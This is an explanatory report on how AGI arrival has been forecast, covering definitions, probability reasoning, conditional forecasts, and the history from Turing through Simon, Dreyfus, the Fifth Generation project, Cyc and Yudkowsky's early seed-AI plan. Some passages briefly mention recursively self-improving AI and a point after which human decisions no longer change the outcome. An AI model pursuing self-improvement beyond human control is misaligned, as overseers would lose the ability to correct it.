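# How long building a general artificial intelligence takes, and how its builders have estimated it

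## What does it mean to ask how long general AI will take?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. It could learn, reason and plan across the fields people work in, whereas a chess or translation program does one thing well. Nobody has built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, and experts disagree about where the threshold lies. Researchers have pursued AGI, and predicted when it would arrive, for as long as the field of artificial intelligence has existed. Several large companies now pursue it openly.

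Estimates of when someone will build a general AI range from next year to the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, and some comes from people using the same words for different questions. They count from different starting points, have different machines in mind, or attach conditions that others leave out when they repeat the number.

### Three clocks

One way to measure how long general AI takes is to count from the start of the field. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, which a machine wins if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), writes that matching human intelligence has been the goal of thousands of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs ever since. Others count from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth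 College launched the field under its present name. As of 2026, the work has lasted 76 years by the first count and 70 by the second, so general AI would have taken many decades even if it were built soon.

People still argue about how long one builder's project takes, counted from the day it began, and how much time is left from today. These can differ greatly for the same event. Shane Legg, who in 2010 co-founded the laboratory now called Google DeepMind, gives even odds that a modest form of AGI will exist by 2028. If it arrives that year, the field will have needed 78 years counting from 1950, or 72 from 1956. DeepMind will have needed 18, and a person asking in late 2026 will have waited about two. Estimates of "multiple decades" and "two years" may therefore refer to the same arrival date.

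A duration also means little without the date it was given. Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder and the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) converted to 2028 or 2029. If he repeats that estimate in a year, the predicted date will be a year later. Legg has instead kept his date, and was still "comfortable" with it in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, so his expected wait has shortened as time has passed.

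### Effort and calendar time

Builders often think in terms of effort, which they measure in person-years. A person-year is the work one person does in a year, so ten people working for three years put in thirty person-years. Thirty people wouldn't necessarily finish the same work in one year, because in AI research one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, and experiments need computing power as well as labour.

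Converting person-years to calendar years is just as easy to get wrong for a builder working alone. If the job needs ten person-years and he can spend a quarter of his working time on it, he should expect it to take forty calendar years, assuming the ten-person-year estimate is right.

Researchers don't regard labour as the only input to AI progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and asked some of them to imagine the past decade with only half as much of each input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. Opinions varied widely, and so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that the surveyors suspected some had misread the question.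 Still, the results are a reason to be wary of estimates that derive a date directly from the number of researchers.

AI systems that do part of the research complicate the conversion further. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, handled this in its early work by splitting the estimate in two, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains. The forecasters first guessed the "human-only time" between two milestones, meaning how long the step would take if only the current human workforce did the software research. They then guessed how many times faster AI would make progress along the way. If H is the human-only time and m(t) is the speed of progress at time t, relative to humans alone, the calendar time T is the solution of

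∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt = H.

A gap of six human-only years closes in three calendar years at a constant speed of 2. It also closes in three if the speed is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, since 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Speed here means the pace of overall progress, not the productivity of the staff. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress at 1.7 times the old pace is a much bigger change than employees who are 1.7 times as productive, because faster employees still have to wait for their experiments to run.

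### Where the finish line stands

Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he counts a machine as AGI if it can do the kinds of mental work most people can ordinarily do, and perhaps more. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he has since split AGI into grades. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people can do, while full AGI can do everything human minds have done, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

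Survey researchers use a different standard, high-level machine intelligence, which involves price as well as skill. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes one of these, the automated coder, in terms of a company's willingness to do without its human staff. Lifland and colleagues describe another, the superhuman AI researcher, in the same way.

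| Finish line | What the machine must do | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | The cognitive tasks an ordinary person can typically do | Exceptional intellectual feats; manual work |
| Full AGI (Legg); AGI (Hassabis) | The full range of human cognition | Manual work |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Find actual use in the economy |
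| Automated coder | Code so well that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Decide which research is worth doing |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Research so well that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Anything outside AI research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Manual work |

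These definitions can't be ranked from least to most demanding. An automated coder could be very bad at much of what an ordinary office worker does, and a minimal AGI might program no better than the ordinary person it matches. A machine that gave legal advice as well as a good lawyer but cost ten times as much could count towards full AGI and would still fall short of high-level machine intelligence.

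A person can give different dates for different kinds of AI without contradicting himself. Legg puts full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. In November 2026, Lifland and his five co-authors all thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027, but their estimates of the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They expect the AI researcher to come first and then be used to build the broader system.

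Small changes in wording can shift the answers by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, though the two events sound nearly the same. The researchers could not explain the gap.

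Definitions also change while the name stays the same, so an old forecast and a new one may be about different systems. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) took the term "high-level machine intelligence" from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who used it for a system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much less demanding standard than beating every worker at every task. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher, by contrast, has become less strict over time. In the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied its work of April 2025, the system had to do the best researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By December the forecasters required only that it match the productivity of a project's best researchers.

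Some disputes about when AGI will arrive are about how far the threshold for AGI is from what anyone can measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast at the time was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades off. A crucial difference between them is how much they think a high benchmark score tells you about general ability, so two people could agree on every test score for the next three years and still be decades apart on AGI.

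When general AI is vaguely defined, a forecast of its arrival is also very hard to prove wrong. The AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make the prediction more precise before it could be tested, and then gave that version about a 6% chance of coming true. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI, meanwhile, have claimed that AGI already exists, which Legg considers premature, according to CNA. People who talk about AI timelines also have different events in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz lists several on his blog, thezvi, including the first physical effects of such a system and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

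### A forecast is a spread of probabilities

Anyone who answers with a single year has squeezed a lot into it. Underneath there should be a probability for each year, with something left over for the distant future and for never. Here is an invented example, as someone might have held it at the start of 2025:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 10% | 13% |
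| 2027 | 16% | 29% |
| 2028 | 12% | 41% |
| 2029 | 7% | 48% |
| 2030 | 6% | 54% |
| 2031–2035 | 16% | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027. But this forecaster gives it only a 16% chance, and thinks there is only a 29% chance that the machine exists by the end of that year. The median, the year when the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. It is later than the mode because the machine could arrive at most two years before 2027 but any number of years after it.

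If general AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the forecaster strikes out the first three rows, which leaves 71 points of probability. Half of that is 35.5, so the new median is where the running total reaches 29 + 35.5 = 64.5, which happens during 2034 if the points for 2031–2035 are spread evenly. The median has moved back four years, though the forecaster has learnt only that general AI hasn't arrived yet. A single delay like this is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, but repeated delays are much stronger evidence.

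The best-known example of this confusion is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took the title for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that when the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Before that clarification was published, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers had compared the old mode with newer central estimates, which made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was.

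Real forecasts can be even more lopsided than the invented one. At the end of 2025, Lifland put the chance of an automated coder at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The gap between the last two dates is more than fifty years, compared with five years between the first two.

Even the wording of the question affects the estimate. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and the other half for the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. Both questions in principle describe the same kind of curve of probability over time, but the median was 34 years away under the first wording and 17 under the second.

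### Forecasts with conditions attached

Most serious forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. For individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Small builders' forecasts usually depend on money. If someone forecasts "ten years, with fifty staff" and then gets five staff, nobody can judge the forecast right or wrong when the ten years are up.

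To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the condition is and how likely AGI is if the condition fails. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of no slowdown is 70%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Quoting only the 60% makes AGI by that date seem more likely than not, when the full forecast puts it slightly below even.

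This matters in practice in late 2026, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower releases of the most advanced models. Legg thought the idea "worth considering", according to CNA. Mowshowitz points out that if companies or governments act on it, the timelines get longer. That delay would not show that anyone had misjudged the technology.

### Who counts as a builder

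In this report, a builder is anyone who estimates how long work they do or direct will take, from a hobbyist with a program on a home computer to Hassabis. Kokotajlo was close to being one while he worked at OpenAI, but as a forecaster at the AI Futures Project he is a well-connected outsider. Most academics who answer surveys fall in between, because they do AI research but few of them run a project to build a general AI.

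Builders are better placed than outsiders to judge how long general AI will take, because they know which experiments failed, what the next system can already do and how much computing power they have on order. This advantage became clear in November 2026, after four researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders could not check the conclusion. Anthropic's staff could check it, but Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said it was still "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

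But people are prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar ones ran late. Selection also shortens builders' estimates, since people who think a general AI is a century away seldom devote their careers to building one. Lifland used to discount the short timelines of people in AI for roughly this reason. The 2017 survey likewise expected experts who did not work on general intelligence to be more cautious than those who did.

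A builder's public estimate may also be meant to attract money, staff or a government's attention. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may believe what he said, but a listener can't treat it as purely a report of his probabilities.

It remains unclear how much builders' estimates need correcting, or even whether the correction always goes in the same direction. Erdil helps run an AI company and expects general AI to take decades. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months and found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had underestimated it.

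## How long did the field's founders and its first large programmes expect to need?

Turing made one of the earliest numerical estimates of how long a thinking machine would take to build. Near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that proposed the imitation game, he guessed the size of the finished program and compared it with how fast he could write code.

### Turing's sixty programmers

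Turing first estimated how much memory a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he favoured the low end. He thought the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of it, and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, or half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He expected engineers to supply the memory without much trouble. He was even less concerned about speed, because the parts of a 1950 computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

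That left the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Sixty people for fifty years is 3,000 person-years. The sum only works if they take very few days off:

60 people × 50 years × 333 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 10⁹ digits.

At 250 working days a year, the team of sixty would have written three quarters of the program after fifty years, and the whole job would take 4,000 person-years. The size of the program is a much bigger uncertainty. If the machine needed 10¹⁰ bits, the lowest estimate for a whole brain, the same team would need 500 years even if they worked every day.

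Turing knew his estimate left out discarded work. It also left out the time needed to find errors and to make the work of sixty people fit together. The largest omission was the time needed to work out a design. A thousand digits a day may be a fair speed for writing a program whose design is settled, but nobody had a design for a mind.

Turing doesn't seem to have got the fifty years from his calculation either. Earlier in the paper he had predicted that by about the end of the century a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. That gave him fifty years, and he seems to have chosen sixty programmers because that many could finish the work in time. His target was also much easier than AGI, since a machine could get through five minutes of questions without being able to do most of what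 people do.

After estimating how long it would take to program an adult mind, Turing remarked that some faster method seemed desirable. He proposed that programmers instead write something like a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then teach it. He assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child, but he didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing had taught one such machine a few things himself, though he admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for this to count as a real success. His only worked estimate was for programming an adult mind directly. He didn't estimate how long the child-machine method would take, or how many attempts it would need. Ten attempts of five years each, made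 one after another, would use up the half-century.

### A summer, and then ten years

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the field's founding document, planned a two-month study by ten men, less than two person-years of work. It started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction, creativity and machines that improve themselves.

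The Dartmouth proposal promised a "significant advance" on one or more of the problems it listed, and gave no date for a machine with human-level abilities. People sometimes misremember it as a plan to solve intelligence in one summer. Even the promise of an advance turned out to be optimistic. John McCarthy, who organised the workshop, said fifty years later that it had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser (2016) reports the remark in a study of early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for which he tracked down many of the original texts.

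Like Turing, the Dartmouth group thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of existing computers, though they wrote that those computers might also be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. Marvin Minsky, another of the proposers, went further in 1961. He said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. According to a comparison that Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704. Anyone who believed that computers were nearly good enough and lacked only the right program had little reason to rule out an early date.

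The first famous deadlines came from Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who had moved into computing, and Allen Newell. With Cliff Shaw, they had built the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in logic. In November 1957 Simon gave a banquet talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, which he and Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages from it.

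Simon's argument began with a distinction between two kinds of problem. Computers were good at well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are not like that: someone drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and has only a vague goal. Simon claimed that heuristic programs, which search selectively using rules of thumb, had begun to solve problems of this second kind. He admitted that successful examples were "still very few". From those examples and the pace of research he made four predictions for the next ten years:

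| Predicted for 1967 | Simon's own verdict in 1994 | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | Missed by a factor of four | 1997, in a match against the champion |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Came true in time | 1996 at the earliest, on a strict reading |
| A computer writes music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | Came true in time | No agreed date |
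| Most theories in psychology are programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Came true in time, with a quibble over "most" | Late 1970s at the earliest, in a looser form |

He gave no number of years for general AI itself. He said that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

The verdicts in the middle column, which come from Stewart's interview with Simon for the magazine *Omni* (*Herbert A. Simon*, 1994), are generous. Simon said he had played records of two computer compositions to several professional musicians without telling them what the music was, and that the musicians found it aesthetically interesting. But Simon had already mentioned in his 1957 talk a computer at the University of Illinois whose music "a competent judge" had called aesthetically interesting. By the standard he applied in 1994, his prediction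 had nearly come true before he made it, but the standard he set in 1957, acceptance by critics, was harder to meet.

He named no example for theorems. The Logic Theorist had proved results that Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had published decades earlier, so it doesn't qualify. A better candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled in 1996, although mathematicians may differ over how important it was.

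The prediction about psychology also took longer than expected to come true. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* describes how slowly psychologists adopted the idea of the mind as a computer program. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was a likely place for the idea to catch on, but it still ran no simulations of thinking in 1969. In 1965–66 its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely accepted the idea only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s.

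Others have judged the predictions much more harshly than Simon did. Dörfler (2021), in *What AI Still Can't Do*, counted only the chess prediction as fulfilled and thought the rest were far from it. The predictions were worded too loosely to test a forecaster, since informed people can still disagree decades later about whether three of the four came true.

Chess, the one clear case, took forty years instead of ten. Simon said in 1994 that it would take forty, and three years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Simon explained that he had missed the original date because he expected excitement about the field to greatly increase work on computer chess, which never happened. He added this condition only in hindsight, as it does not appear in the 1957 prediction.

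It is also doubtful that more programmers would have been enough in the 1960s. *Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983) reports a talk in which Simon said the strongest chess programs examined between half a million and a million possibilities before each move. In his 1994 interview, he put the figure at 50 million. People examine about a hundred, and Simon had hoped to win by making computers that selective. Computers eventually won largely through a great deal of extra computing power, which the founders had thought they could nearly do without.

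People also learned less about general intelligence from the win than the founders had expected. In a book Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding great chess playing meant understanding the core of human thought. If so, a champion chess program would have been most of the way to AGI, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

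Simon never accepted that he had predicted badly. In 1998 a computer scientist asked him for a source for his chess prediction, in an exchange recorded as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon replied that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position.

### Twenty years, or a generation

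Simon's other famous forecast was that within twenty years, machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Writers usually date it to a 1965 book, which would make the deadline 1985, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. In the surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser also provides, Simon was discussing which jobs people would keep. He expected them to keep those where they had the greatest comparative advantage: some manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

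Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence. He seems right about cost, since the standard requires machines to be cheaper than workers at everything, and the machines Simon predicted would not be. But Simon did claim that machines would be technically capable of doing everything workers do, and in 1980 they were not close. He was much more accurate about the order in which jobs would become easy to automate. In 1983, after the twenty years had run out, he told a business audience that it had proved much easier to automate a professor or a businessman than a bulldozer operator. He still saw no limit to what computers could do, though he thought people had exaggerated the rate of change in robotics.

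Minsky's forecasts were vaguer. In 1961 he said machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is twenty-five or thirty years, he expected this by the 1990s.

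The most extreme quotation attributed to Minsky is probably unreliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also misspelled the name of its subject, the robot Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and suggested that Shakey could explore the moon unaided for months. According to one historian of the field, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. One of Shakey's developers said that Darrach had never seen a demonstration.

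Minsky later said that in those years he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser couldn't confirm this, and the earliest version he found was from 1977, when McCarthy said "five to 500 years". McCarthy explained that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, and put the requirement at 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. He may have expected faster progress when he was younger. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

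I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, was unusual among the early forecasters because he gave numbers with a margin of error and revised them in print. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1989, provided that anyone managed it within a century. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would begin to design better machines and take over the hardest problems in science. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years. This date was sixteen years later than the one he had given in 1962, although the forecasts don't describe quite the same event.

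Good's 1962 reasoning shows how a builder could arrive at a short estimate. He thought the main problem was to make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. Teachers and the machine itself would complete its development. He estimated the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. This range covers uncertainty about the machine's price, but doesn't allow for the possibility that lizard, baby and Newton are not stages of a single progression.

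### How many people believed it?

Most early AI publications don't say when human-level AI would arrive, so these forecasts can make it seem as if the whole field expected to finish by 1980. Only five of the 65 published forecasts in one collection were made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. Muehlhauser concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that some of the earliest researchers did expect human-level AI within a couple of decades, but that later writers have often exaggerated the early optimism. Researchers who thought the goal was far away may have had less reason to write about it.

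Nobody seems to have surveyed the field until 1972. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it isn't clear whether Donald Michie ran the poll himself, and he says little about how it worked. Respondents estimated when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. About 27% chose twenty years or less, 32% between twenty and fifty, and 42% more than fifty.

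The first group's forecast had failed by 1992, while the largest group's could still come true in 2022. If the middle group's answers are spread evenly over their thirty years, the poll's median is around 2014. So by 1972 most people in and around the field did not expect human-level machines nearly as soon as Simon had. The poll doesn't show what they thought in 1960, before a decade of disappointments, or how sure they were of their answers.

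The optimists seem to have had trouble persuading people even at the start. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky both pressed John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Pierce said he was no expert on computers, but he did not change his mind. He asked "Will I live so long?" when Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person.

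Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had signed the Dartmouth proposal, was cautious as well. He told the same panel that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might require a different type of computer from existing ones, in which components perform a function as a group and no single component has an easily described job. He said people might find such a computer very hard to design. His description fits the artificial neural networks in today's AI systems fairly well, but he wrote in 1963 that he didn't expect spectacular results from that line of research within a decade or two. He thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

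Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed. He thinks he might well have shared the optimism of people like Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them. If he had studied it for more than 40, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He concedes he can't know this, because he read the old arguments already knowing how the next fifty years turned out.

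### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early case against the founders' estimates of how far they had to go, in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He found that in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, programs had quickly succeeded on simple cases, but progress had slowed when researchers moved on to harder ones. Optimists took the early successes as progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus argued that a program could handle simple cases with methods that would not work on much harder ones, such as checking a long list of possibilities, while people see what matters in a situation without checking everything else.

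Simon's figures for chess show why early progress can mislead. Each player chooses from about 20 moves at a turn, so looking two moves ahead, one by each player, means considering about 400 positions. Looking three ahead means 8,000, and looking six ahead means 64 million. Six moves therefore take 8,000 times as much searching as three, although a programmer whose program looks three ahead may feel halfway to six.

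Simon knew this, and his answer was heuristics, good rules of thumb that eliminate most of the possibilities. He and Dreyfus disagreed about whether rules that worked on one problem would carry over to the rest. The General Problem Solver, which Simon and Newell built after the Logic Theorist, illustrates the difficulty. Simon explained it to Stewart with the example of getting to the airport. The program compares its location with its destination, finds a difference of twenty miles, and searches its memory for something that reduces distance, such as a taxi, which it can get by telephoning. This method is general, but it depends on someone having stored the facts that taxis reduce distance and telephones summon taxis. Someone would have to store a vast number of such facts for the program to handle an ordinary day's problems.

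The founders' language may also have made general AI seem closer. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in 1958 that it was irresponsible to say that machines "think", "learn" and "create" without explaining what the words meant for a machine. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people. If their Logic Theorist already thought in that full sense, the hard part was done and they only had to widen the range of problems it could solve.

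Simon attributed to Bellman the comparison of AI researchers with people who climb a tree to get to the moon and report good progress all the way to the top. Simon defended the field by saying that the amount of published research had grown steadily for 35 years, and that physics had also had confused periods between its great ones. He also complained that critics kept changing the standard, so that as soon as a computer played decent chess they asked if it could do hopscotch. The complaint is partly fair, but the number of papers measures how active researchers are, and it could grow just as steadily whether or not they were getting closer to their goal.

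Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak but concluded that it was "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". AI researchers hardly answered it at the time, and often misrepresented it when they did. Dreyfus made it easier to misrepresent by writing that a "digital computer" could not do certain things when he meant a computer programmed with the rule-based methods of the day. Critics of AI enjoyed the fact that a ten-year-old had beaten Simon's chess program, but a later program beat Dreyfus, to Simon's pleasure.

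The argument shows only that success on easy cases is weak evidence that the goal is near. It isn't evidence that the goal is far away, and it gives no date for reaching it, since another method might get there quickly.

### Two programmes with schedules

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had become wary of predicting human-level machines. The British government had cut its support after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and the American military's research agency had reduced its funding. When funding returned in the early 1980s, it went mainly to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

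Muehlhauser found that the excitement of those years was mostly about such products. He knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three compared trends in computing power with estimates of the brain's. In 1984 senior researchers held a panel to warn one another about inflated expectations, and the term "AI winter" comes from that discussion. Still, two programmes of the period aimed at something broader than a product and gave numerical estimates of the work involved.

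Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The machines would run logical inference on many processors at once, and were meant to converse in ordinary language, translate, and recognise speech and pictures. The government opened an institute for the project in 1982 and spent roughly $400 million over the decade. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Simon told a business audience in 1983 that he didn't see the Japanese project as a threat.

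The project ended in 1992, more or less on schedule. Its engineers had built working parallel machines and software for them, but not a computer that could converse, translate or see as the planners had first imagined. Industry showed little interest in the hardware because ordinary computers had meanwhile become fast and cheap. The engineering schedule held up fairly well, but the planners had wrongly assumed that fast enough logical inference would make language and perception manageable. Another five years of building inference machines would probably not have changed that. This is the case that most resembles Dreyfus's warning, since the team made the progress it had planned without achieving the intelligence it expected to follow.

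Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984, also at MCC. He wanted to supply the everyday knowledge that the General Problem Solver and the expert systems both lacked, and that people never bother to write down, such as that a person can't be in two places at once or that water runs downhill. His staff would enter it by hand as logical statements until the system had enough to learn the rest by reading ordinary text. The estimate usually quoted from Lenat, made in 1986, is 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work, or ten years for a team of 35.

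Lenat kept working on the project until he died in 2023. The figures most often given for the late 2010s are about 25 million rules and facts and well over 1,000 person-years of work. The labour was therefore at least three times the estimate, an ordinary overrun for an ambitious software project, while the content was a hundred times the estimate. The two content counts aren't quite comparable, because the later one includes many simple facts that nobody would have called rules in 1986. Even so, the staff seem to have entered knowledge faster than Lenat had planned, but that knowledge achieved less than he had expected.

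Cyc could draw long chains of inference that its users could inspect, and its company sold applications to government agencies and businesses. But it never became able to learn most of what it needed by reading, which was the goal of the whole plan. It fell short even with a hundred times the planned content. That fits better with a method that could not reach the goal at that scale, and perhaps not at any scale people could afford, than with a project that was running late. Lenat was more hopeful, and towards the end of his life he argued for combining Cyc's explicit reasoning with language models, which learn from text without anyone entering rules.

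Cyc is also the closest anyone has come to trying Turing's first method, which was to write out an adult mind by hand. Its staff put in at least a third of the 3,000 person-years he had allowed for the method.

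## How have people working alone or in small teams estimated their own projects?

Cyc had taken about a thousand person-years of work by the late 2010s, and Turing allowed 3,000 for programming an adult mind. Ten people would need about a century to do the first amount of work and three centuries to do the second. Anyone who expects to build a general AI with a few colleagues in a decade or two must think that the job is far smaller than these figures suggest, or that the machine will do most of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early estimates survive in unusual detail, came to believe both.

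### A program that would finish itself

In late 1998, Yudkowsky, who was nineteen and self-taught, told an internet mailing list that he could build a superhuman intelligence for about the same amount as other members expected self-replicating machines to cost, which was roughly a billion dollars at the low end. He had in mind what he called a seed AI. People would have to write only the first version, which would be less intelligent than a person but able to improve its own design, and then use its greater intelligence to improve the design again.

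Another member, Eugene Leitl, asked for a schedule that allowed for the lessons of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on why large software projects run late. Yudkowsky had no schedule, and replied that he hadn't heard any "from the people who said they'd remodel the basement in two weeks" either. His cost estimate was a "Pure Intuitive figure", based on how many programmers and how much time he thought the design would need. He expected it to be the largest and most complex program people would ever have to write.

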